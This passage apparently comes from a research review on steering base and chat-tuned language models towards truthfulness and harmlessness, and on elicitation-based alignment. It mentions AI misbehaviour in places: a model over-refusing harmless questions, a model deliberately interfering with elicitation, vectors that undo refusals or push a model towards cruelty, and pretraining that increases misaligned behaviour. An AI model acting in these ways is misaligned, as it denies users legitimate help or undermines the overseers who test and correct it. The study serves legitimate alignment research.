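An earlier study of truthfulness found a larger gap between base and chat-tuned models. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023; not the team that developed RAIN) steered LLaMA 7B and two chat-tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

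The researchers steered attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and kept the most accurate heads, 48 in their preferred setting. As the model wrote each token, they shifted the output of every chosen head by

α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the typical spread of activations along it, and α is the strength.

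The main score is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative, so a model that always says "I have no comment" gets zero. A separate multiple-choice test checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

| Model | Written answers, before | Written answers, steered | Gain in points | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, steered | Gain in points |
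|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, base | 30.5% | 42.3% | 11.8 | 25.7% | 28.8% | 3.1 |
| Alpaca 7B | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.6 | 27.8% | 31.9% | 4.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 51.5% | 74.0% | 22.5 | 33.3% | 38.9% | 5.6 |

The base model gained least on both tests. Its gain was about a third of Alpaca's on written answers but three quarters on multiple choice, where it did not have to write anything. This suggests that much of Alpaca's advantage came from being better at turning the steering into a usable answer. The comparison with Vicuna doesn't support this, because the base model's gain was about half of Vicuna's on both tests.

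Steering also changed the tuned models' predictions on ordinary web text two to five times as much as it changed the base model's. Some of the tuned models' larger gains may therefore come from steering having a stronger overall effect on them, rather than from a better link between representing the truth and writing it.

The base LLaMA's activations contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect. A probe on the best attention head separated true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, and Li and colleagues report a gap of about 40 percentage points between what probes could identify and what the model wrote. Worked examples in the prompt closed more of this gap than steering did. In a comparison that used only 5% of the questions as material, the examples raised the base model's score from 30.5% to 49.5%, steering raised it to 43.5%, and the two together raised it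 to 51.4%. The examples may have helped by showing what kind of person was answering, which a vector for truth does not do.

### The examples behind the vector

How a researcher computes a direction can matter as much as the model. In the base LLaMA, steering along the probes' directions raised the score on written answers by only 4.3 points, compared with 11.8 for the difference of averages and 0.7 for a random direction. A researcher who had tried only the probes' directions might have concluded that the base model was almost impossible to steer towards truth.

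Bodin and colleagues varied only the examples. They built seven refusal vectors, each from a different safety dataset, for Tülu-3-8B, a chat-tuned model made from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They measured each vector's steerability, which is how often it could change the model's response at one or more of the strengths they tried. On harmful requests the vector had to turn a refusal into an answer, and on harmless ones it had to turn an answer into a refusal. A steerability of 1 means the vector succeeded on every request where it could have made a difference.

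Steerability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the seven datasets. With the same dataset, Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differed by only 0.03 to 0.14. Changing the dataset could therefore matter more than changing the model.

Choosing different examples from the same pool had an even larger effect. Vectors from random sets of 256 examples gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an average steerability of 0.94. The researchers also ranked the examples with a score meant to identify text from a model's training data, although this model probably had not trained on any of them. A vector from the 256 top-ranked examples reached only 0.49, and the model produced broken text on 41% of the prompts.

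Both models are chat-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how much the data would matter in a base model. But it does mean that the examples alone could easily produce a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points between a base model and its chat-tuned version. The gap between the base Llama and its supervised version in refusals of harmless requests was larger, at 41 points, though that study scored success differently.

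Comparing a base model with a chat-tuned model can be unfair even when both are given the same examples. A chat-tuned model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests partly because it is about to decline the former and answer the latter. In a base model that complies with both, the difference may mainly reflect the subject matter of the requests. This is why Wolf and colleagues had to contrast answers instead of requests in the base Llama 2 13B. The vector from answers may have worked because it captured harm better, or because the good answers contained the language of refusal.

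### Borrowing a better direction

If a base model's own direction is the problem, a direction from its chat-tuned version might work better. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues tested this with formatting instructions in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (2025). They recorded a model's activations on requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", with and without an added instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The average difference gave a vector for that instruction.

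Vectors from the chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B made the base versions follow format instructions more often. In the 2B base model, these vectors worked better than the model's own, whether or not the prompt stated the instruction. A brevity vector from the chat-tuned 9B model also shortened the base model's answers, and stronger steering shortened them further.

The base models could therefore act on these directions even though post-training had not taught them to follow instructions. The 2B model's own vectors were probably worse because a base model processes "Format the output as JSON" as just another sentence in a document. A program checked most of the formats, so a preference for assistant-style wording cannot explain the result. But the vectors concerned the form of an answer, and writing JSON might be easier for a base model than recognising that a request is dangerous.

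Experiments with chat-tuned models also show that naming a vector after the examples that produced it can mislead. When Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from instructions to leave out a word, it made that word more likely. To make the word less likely, they built a vector for including it and subtracted that vector. A vector made from requests about bombs could likewise push a base model towards writing about bombs instead of declining to help.

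### Unreliable vectors

A steering vector with a good average effect can still push many answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets of two-choice questions on chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured how far steering moved the model towards the intended answer. In several datasets, it moved the model away from that answer on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this, since a vector that shifts half the answers by +3 and the other half by −1 has an average effect of +1.

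The answer format was part of the problem. The researchers had randomised which letter stood for the intended answer, but the models were still easier to steer towards A on some datasets and towards B on others. They were also often easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No".

The same datasets tended to be difficult in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. A low success rate on a base model may therefore come from a concept or dataset that is hard to steer in any model. Researchers can check this by testing the chat-tuned version on the same data. As in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, however, success on the chat-tuned version does not prove that the data suit the base model.

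*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tests steering vectors on the chat-tuned Llama 2 7B across 36 datasets. The vectors worked more reliably when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations lay further apart along the steering direction. Researchers can measure both before steering, as a warning that a vector may be unreliable.

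Agreement matters because activation differences that point in very different directions can have the same average as differences that nearly align. Suppose two pairs of examples have activation differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of nearly 1 with it. Two other pairs, with differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), have the same average, but each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the average describes neither difference well.

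Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Researchers can measure this without steering the base model. If harmful and harmless examples differed in a consistent direction in the chat-tuned model but not in the base model, a badly estimated direction would be a likely reason why steering fails there.

### How hard to push

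A good vector can still fail if the model starts far from the desired behaviour. Wolf and colleagues derive a lower bound on a score *B*, which is −1 if a model always fulfils harmful instructions and +1 if it always declines:

*B* ≥ tanh(*kr* + arctanh *B*₀)

Here *B*₀ is the score without steering, *r* is the steering strength, and *k* depends partly on how well the vector separates good answers from bad ones. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat where its value is close to −1 or +1. A model that almost never declines starts on a flat part of the curve, so weak steering hardly changes its behaviour.

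Suppose the bound is a good estimate and *k* is 1. A model that declines 20% of requests has a score of −0.6 and needs a steering strength of 0.69 to decline 50%. A model that declines 1% has a score of −0.98 and needs 2.30, about 3.3 times as much. The loss of accuracy on unrelated questions grows roughly with the square of the strength, so the second model would lose about eleven times as much accuracy. A base model that rarely declines could therefore seem much harder to steer than one that declines more often, even if its concept of harm were just as good.

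A low starting point is unlikely to explain why the base Llama refused fewer harmless requests than its supervised version after steering, since both refused 1% of them before steering. Wolf and colleagues also succeeded in steering the base Llama 2 13B despite its low starting point. At a steering strength of 2.5, its score for harmful instructions rose from negative to positive, while its performance on exam questions fell only moderately.

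*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why strong steering makes text repetitive. In the paper's simplified model, each concept has its own set of words. Steering with strength α multiplies each word's probability by e^(α*M*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *M* is higher for words that are more likely after texts about the target concept than after the contrasting texts.

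Suppose a reply can begin with "First", "Well" or "Sorry", with *M* equal to 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength α | "First" | "Well" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

"Well" becomes more likely at first as the strength increases, then less likely as "Sorry" takes over. With enough strength, the model almost always chooses the word with the highest *M*. The vector has the same effect on the next word, so the text can become "Sorry sorry sorry". Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this rise and fall in practical language models too. They infer that steering has a useful range of strengths, where words related to the target have become more likely but no single word is almost certain. The range differs between prompts, so a fixed strength can be too weak for some and too strong for others.

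Steering can greatly reduce fluency even when it works. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits and misaligned behaviour. However, the average coherence score was 49.3 for steered text, compared with about 88 for prompted text.

Among base models, Mistral-7B fits this explanation best. Its answers on the moral questionnaire hardly changed, even at a steering strength that lowered its exam score. But a badly estimated direction would produce the same pattern. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart by testing a better direction that damages unrelated text by the same amount. If the answers then changed, the original direction was badly estimated.

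### Who is speaking, and what counts as an answer

A vector for declining may change how a base model writes a reply to the question about a neighbour's email. But if the model continues with a second question or a crime novel instead of a reply, the text contains nobody who could decline. A chat-tuned model rarely has this problem, because it writes as an assistant by default.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) gives some indirect evidence that this matters. The method learns an adjustment to a model's layers from pairs of prompts that differ in one phrase, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest". Clark tests the model on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. Across seven Olmo 3 models, steerability varied with the stage of post-training, and the base model scored zero. Clark suggests it may have failed because it had not learned to follow instructions.

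A related possibility is that "You are dishonest" gives a base model little information about who will write the next line. The Olmo 3 7B base model can be steered, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues pushed it towards cruelty with vectors made from descriptions of a character called Alex. But the two studies used different methods and traits, so comparing them cannot show that the lack of an identified speaker caused Clark's result.

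The experiments with Alex offer a closer comparison because they tested the same vectors on different kinds of text. All three evil vectors had their smallest effect on stories about unnamed people, a larger one on openings about Alex, and the largest on dialogues in which Alex answered someone directly. We would expect this order if steering worked better with a definite speaker. But cruelty may also be easier to express, or easier for the judge to detect, in a reply to someone with a problem.

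Scoring could also miss successes. Suppose a steered base model continues the question about the email with "My brother did this to me and I've never trusted him since". This is an objection to the act, but it would count as a failure because it contains no stock refusal. But in the one direct comparison, on the base Gemma 2 9B without steering, a safety classifier found only slightly more refusals than a count of stock phrases did. Phrase counts can also overstate success, because they include incompetent refusals. Researchers could measure both errors with little effort by having people read the steered answers from existing studies.

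### The likeliest explanations for harm

The least likely explanation for most of these failures is that the model lacks the concept entirely. Probes on base models detected harm in wording the probes were not trained on, larger base models could often judge their own replies, and the base Llama-3.1-8B, without any steering, refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones. Some small models may still lack a usable concept, since LLaMA 7B's judgements of harm were little better than chance.

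Bad steering directions are the explanation for failure with the most direct evidence. Wolf and colleagues turned a failure into a success by changing the examples, and the experiments on truth and format show how much a better direction can help a base model. But bad directions cannot explain every failure, because in three base models, vectors from the models' own activations produced refusals about as well as vectors from their chat-tuned versions.

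Another likely cause is a weak link between recognising harm and acting on it. LLaMA 30B could write instructions for hacking a computer and then, during a search, reject them as harmful. The link might be weak partly because a base model has no stable speaker, so it can recognise that a request is dangerous and still predict a reply from someone who doesn't care. For harm, this remains a hypothesis. Broken text and narrow scoring probably make some results look worse, but there is little evidence that either is the main cause of failure.

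The missing experiment would keep the vector the same and change only the speaker. A researcher could give a base model matched harmful and harmless requests and introduce the person replying as an unidentified stranger, an advice columnist or a swindler, without mentioning danger or refusal. For each speaker, the researcher would record the model's one-word answer to "Could this hurt someone?" and a full reply, which people would judge without knowing whether the model had been steered. To confirm that steering works in this set-up, the researcher would also steer the model with a truth vector. The researcher would then repeat the test with harm vectors taken from the base model's requests, its answers and its chat-tuned version, all at strengths that do equal damage to unrelated text.

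If steering made the columnist decline harmful requests but had no effect on the stranger's replies, the lack of a stable speaker would be a good explanation for the failure. If the one-word answers changed but every speaker still helped, the model would have a concept of harm that was not linked to action. If only the chat-tuned model's vector worked, the problem would be the base model's own directions. If the truth vector worked but no harm vector did, with any speaker or at any strength, we would have much better evidence than we have now that the base model lacks a usable concept of harm.

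## What this means for alignment by elicitation

Elicitation-based alignment is the view that a model learns what it needs to know about human values in pretraining, and that alignment mainly has to bring this knowledge out. In the strong version of this view, pretraining supplies the values themselves, so one of the many characters a base model can write already behaves well and alignment only has to select it. In the weak version, pretraining supplies concepts, such as what counts as harm, and post-training has to connect them to the model's behavior.

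The LLaMA 30B base model fits the weak form better. It labelled its own hacking instructions as harmful when a search procedure prompted it to evaluate them, but without the search it wrote them. If the strong form is right, a good prompt or a few examples should make such a model safe. If only the weak form is right, safety depends on whether the model acts on its concept of harm, and even a model that recognises harm well can fail to do so.

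### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The strong form grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They reasoned that a small set of examples should then be enough. They collected 1,000 prompts with answers in the style of a helpful assistant, and a model fine-tuned on them followed instructions well.

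The hypothesis covers knowledge and format but not values. A tendency to refuse requests for bomb recipes is not clearly knowledge or format. The strong form of elicitation-based alignment therefore adds the claim that a model acquires good values along with the knowledge.

Later tests challenged even the original hypothesis, which Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call "at best, an over-simplification". In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, they fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and scored them on objective benchmarks instead of human preferences. Performance kept improving significantly as they added examples, and suitable post-training also helped models learn new knowledge.

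*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of post-training that only restyles a model's choice of words and added it to the base model. With this addition, the base model matched the post-trained model on safety and toxicity, but not on mathematics or truthfulness.

The safety result seems to favour the strong form, but tests made up of harmful requests are easy to pass. The experiment with supplied openings showed that a few words of refusal are often enough to pass them.

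### Measuring how much a model already contains

Supporters of the hypothesis had pointed to three kinds of evidence: a model can learn a task from a few examples, from changes to a few of its weights, or from a prompt alone, as with URIAL. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three on one scale by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length. They define the complexity of a task *T* at a performance level δ as

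*C*(*T*, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on *T*

and the complexity given a model with weights θ as

*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program that can also use θ

The information a model contains about a task is the size of the program needed to do the task without the model, minus the size needed with it. Suppose a program needs 10 gigabytes to solve 90% of a set of school mathematics problems without a pretrained model, but only 150 kilobytes with one. The model then contains nearly all the information the task requires. The hypothesis is that many complex and useful tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available.

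No one can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers built working programs and measured their lengths, which gives an upper limit on the shortest. They counted the script and any examples, weights or prompts it contained, but not standard software libraries. With SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, they found that programs of 151 kilobytes could perform strongly on some tasks.

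Getting the best available performance out of a pretrained model took much longer programs, typically megabytes to gigabytes in size. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. Post-training thus made it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining had made possible, which helps explain why Zhou and colleagues succeeded with 1,000 examples while Raghavendra and colleagues kept finding gains from more.

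Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied mathematics, translation and instruction following, not harm. By their measure, some safety behaviour probably needs only a short program, since steering vectors and prompts such as URIAL are small. But a prompt that describes a swindler can be as short as one that describes a careful adviser. A short program therefore shows that pretraining supplied the concept, as the weak form requires, but the strong form also needs evidence that the model favours the adviser.

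### Replacing human labels with the model's own

Developers usually teach a model what people want by having people label examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced these labels with ones from the base model itself. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It then searches for the set of True and False labels with the highest score:

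score = α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability measures how well the base model predicts each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives the labels. Contradictions are pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as calling A better than B and also B better than A. The number α sets the balance between predictability and contradictions.

To illustrate the score, Wen and colleagues use four claims:

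1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating a program's tests.

Marking claims 2 and 4 as true fits a single idea of harmlessness, so each label helps the model predict the others. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, the predictability is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.4. Marking claims 2 and 3 as true fits no obvious idea. If the probabilities fall to 0.4, the predictability is about −3.7, and the first set scores higher. Labels would also be very predictable if they were all the same, which is why the score penalises contradictions.

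The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it labels or relabels one example, resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with an early mistake, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers can then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels. Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

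### What the method achieved

On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness from the Alpaca dataset, the base Llama 3.1 70B model fine-tuned on its own labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 65.5% after fine-tuning on human labels, with one annotator per comparison, and 65.2% after fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels. Guessing would give 50%. The model's own labels were therefore at least as useful as an individual person's, but the advantage was small and the task combined helpfulness with harmlessness. One example compares attempts to design a sudoku puzzle, which a model could judge correctly without considering harm.

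Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a full assistant. Anthropic's base model for Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers by which answer was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a reward model, which scores answers, on these labels, then used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning on 250,000 attempts at tasks. They compared this assistant with one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. A third reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, rated the two assistants about equal on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

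This is the best evidence that a capable base model can supply a good judge of harmlessness. It supports the weak form of elicitation-based alignment, because the base model provided the judgement and a large amount of reinforcement learning tied that judgement to the assistant's behaviour. People also chose which qualities to ask about. Wen and colleagues expect people to keep doing this, for example by writing principles and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

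The researchers point out that Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text did not include the production data used to train the assistant, so its base model had not memorised the answers. But contamination remains possible, because the pretraining text of a base model from 2025 could have contained a great deal about chatbots, including what their developers mean by "helpful, harmless, and honest".

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, the same method, ICM, reached at least 81% accuracy on a set of common moral judgements in all four base models tested, beating their chat-tuned versions. It also reduced social bias. On a test of whether models affirmed the same human rights for 213 groups of people, the base models made errors in 12.0% of cases, the chat-tuned models in 9.9%, and the base models with ICM in 4.1%. Ordinary post-training evidently left much of the base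 models' ability to judge unused.

### Where unsupervised elicitation fails

ICM finds a concept only if it is salient to the model, meaning it is one of the first ideas the examples bring out. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model's answers matched that person's preference no more often than chance, because ordinary writing doesn't link a poem's quality with the sun. Developers who want an assistant to follow an unusual rule, such as a hospital's policy on who may see a record, would have to state the rule.

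*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) found that much simpler methods often did almost as well. On Alpaca, the base model's accuracy with one randomly labelled example was within a point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Across several datasets, prompts with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correct examples.

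A random label contains no information about harm, so the example must have helped by showing the model what kind of question it was answering. This strengthens the case that the base model already had a concept of harm. It also means Alpaca is an easy test, and matching human labels on it is less impressive than it sounds.

The advantage of human labels also grew with more data. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by roughly 10 points with correct labels, and by less or not at all with the unsupervised methods. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* explains that larger training runs probably teach the model something new instead of only drawing out what it already knows. Raghavendra and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about post-training in general.

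*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) made the tests harder in ways that might occur in real use. The team used the Llama 3.1 8B and 70B base models and replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. They also tested several kinds of probe.

The models' labels often followed a more salient feature than the one the researchers asked about. When the question was whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. When it was whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. A method meant to find subtle harm could fail in the same way, by flagging rude but harmless advice and missing a polite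 scam.

Harms were also hard to detect when they were rare in the training examples. The researchers tried to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe, as a company's real records might be. All but one method had an AUC of 0.75 or less. The exception, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 in the 70B model but only 0.67 in the 8B model.

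A developer might not notice such failures, because unsupervised methods are most useful where no one has reliable labels for checking the results directly. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could seem to work until it fails badly.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that labelling by coherence works when the pretrained model's expectations are already close to the process that produces the correct answers. For harm, the judgements a base model has absorbed must therefore be close to the ones we want. They may be close for burglary, but a mistake that millions of people make consistently is also coherent, so the method could reproduce it.

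### What people would say and what the model knows

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described a deeper version of this problem, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, while anyone watching the screen believes it is safe.

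Suppose developers train this AI to answer questions, using only cases where people know the truth. It could learn to report what it knows, or to report what a person watching the screen would believe. Both policies give the same answers in every training case, so the training data cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ when people are wrong, which is when the AI's knowledge would be most valuable.

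Harm raises the same difficulty. Most online advice might treat a combination of two medicines as safe, even though a model could infer from their chemistry that it is dangerous. A harm direction that tracked people's objections instead of danger would miss this. Most tests on base models use bomb recipes, computer break-ins and mocked children. People object to all of these, so the tests cannot reveal this fault.

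Canavan and colleagues showed the problem in a small experiment. They gave a base model one correct and one incorrect solution to each mathematics problem, and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods' accuracy at finding the correct solution fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. With the character added, the methods had partly switched to finding what the character believed.

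A similar test for harm would use facts that a base model has demonstrably learned but popular writing gets wrong. If a harm direction matched those facts, it would represent more than public opinion.

### Knowing and caring

A model that knows what is harmful may still not avoid it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, have long stressed this. In 2013 MIRI's Rob Bensinger compared a dangerous AI to a genie that understands a wish perfectly but doesn't care what the wisher meant. He argued that programmers have to give an AI its goals before it is clever enough to understand theirs. By the time it did understand, it would already be pursuing its own goals, and learning that its programmers regretted them would give it no reason to change.

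Matthew Barnett agreed that understanding is not the same as caring. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that MIRI had also expected it to be hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes roughly as people would. He thought GPT-4 could do this almost as well as an average person, at least for outcomes described in text, and that developers could just ask it. This would not make an AI care about the ranking, but it would give developers a target for the AI's goals.

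Much of the dispute concerns a parable by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the parable, someone has a machine that can bring about any outcome, and uses it to get their mother as far as possible from the centre of a burning building. The building explodes and throws her body into the air. The person hadn't specified that she should be alive, unhurt and not traumatised, among many other things.

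Barnett took the parable as a warning that human values would be hard to specify. In a preface added in 2024, Yudkowsky denies that he ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding or predicting those values. He writes that their complexity matters for what developers need to make the AI want. On this view, GPT-4's sensible answers are progress on the easier part of the problem.

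Other participants in the debate questioned how much a good source of answers is worth. One pointed out that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is also a short specification, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model's judgement could be part of the system that makes the decision. A third argued that as models improve, every goal becomes easier to specify, including bad ones, so developers need the good goal to become easier to specify relative to the bad ones. This objection also applies to the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured.

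Barnett's evidence came from GPT-4, a chat-tuned model whose good answers might have come from post-training. Steering studies of base models show that much of the relevant understanding comes before that. This weakens Bensinger's premise about the order of events, at least for language models, because a usable concept of harm can exist before developers start shaping an assistant's goals. Developers can then point to that concept instead of defining harm from scratch.

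The results provide much less evidence about whether a model cares. When a researcher uses a vector or a search to make a base model's text kinder, the researcher is causing the concept to affect the output. A model that cared would avoid harm without this help, even when a harmful answer was more likely or better rewarded. Base models are also poorly suited to testing for this tendency, because they have no default character until post-training gives them one.

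### What developers should do about a failure

When steering a base model towards harmlessness fails, the right response depends on the cause. If developers estimated the steering direction badly, they need better elicitation, such as new examples, a vector borrowed from a chat-tuned model or a method like ICM. If the vector makes the text incoherent before it changes behaviour, a prompt may work instead. If the score missed objections phrased in unusual words, they only need to fix the score. None of these failures would be a reason to retrain the model.

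If a model recognises harm but doesn't reliably act on that recognition, it needs post-training. Developers would do better to train it on pairs of requests that share alarming words but differ in whether anyone could get hurt than to just teach it to refuse more, since it may then refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. They could then check whether the model's answers follow its own judgement of harm.

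If the model lacks a stable character, a prompt can supply one for a short, friendly conversation. A prompt is unlikely to be enough for a public chatbot, because the fourteen sample conversations helped little against hostile users. Post-training can make the character more durable.

Elicitation cannot help if the model lacks the concept. A larger model may have it, and post-training may be able to teach part of it, since Raghavendra and colleagues found that models can learn new information at that stage. The remaining option is to change the pretraining data.

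### Putting values into the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this option directly by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion about AI behaviour. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

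Because the researchers controlled the pretraining text, this is much stronger evidence about what pretraining causes than any study of a finished base model. But it is more about the models' predictions of AI behavior than about their concept of harm. A model could have an equally good concept of cruelty in both conditions and still learn from one set of documents that AI systems behave badly. This fits the view that a base model is a mixture of characters and that the data affects how the character called "AI" behaves.

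The labelled text in *Safety Pretraining* also made models less harmful, and the safety data in *Similar Models Learn Differently* led to more refusals after preference training. These results complicate the strong form of elicitation-based alignment. What a base model learns depends on what its developers include, filter and repeat in the data, so its values are partly the result of their choices. Developers could make the strong form truer by writing good values into the data, but much of the alignment work would then happen before there was anything to elicit.

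### How far the evidence reaches

Success on plain cases of harm is weak evidence of success on hard ones. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ICM did much better on everyday moral judgements than on a test of utilitarian reasoning, which concerns how actions affect people's wellbeing. On that test, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 52% to 60%. Mistral-7B also reached 60%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 82%. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs. However, their sample question is only about which of two games of hide-and-seek was more pleasant, one that made a little brother giggle or one that tired him out enough for a nap. Real dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to prevent an injury, could be harder.

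Some moral questions have no agreed answer, and a good elicitation method should give uncertain scores on them. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with contested political claims and compared the scores. If a method's scores were confident on mathematics and uncertain on politics, nearly all the variation in them would come from the mathematics problems. For every unsupervised method they tested, mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation, so the scores were about as confident on political claims as on mathematics problems.

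People also disagree about whether "human values" means what people say when asked or what they would endorse after long and careful reflection. The tests on base models measure agreement with the first. If the two differ, a model could score perfectly and still have learned the wrong target.

Elicitation can help a model outperform people. Wen and colleagues used ICM to have Llama 3.1 70B guess whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. But the researchers could check the guesses because they knew each writer's gender. If a far more capable model judged a new technology safe, people might have no way to check. Canavan and colleagues also did not study models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, which a highly capable system might do.

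Failures on small open models are similarly limited as evidence, because a method that fails on a 7-billion-parameter base model could work well on one of the most capable. ICM did moderately worse than correct labels on a truthfulness test with Llama 3.1 8B, but about as well with the 70B model. The judgements of harm that guided RAIN's search also improved greatly with model size.

Outside researchers can seldom find out, because companies rarely let them use the base versions of their leading models. Wen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, had access to the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Independent groups mostly rely on models with published weights, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Olmo 3 32B. Even with those models, replication has been difficult. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM on the Alpaca data with the original code and settings, the accuracy of its labels rose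 to about 75% and then fell to 46%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.
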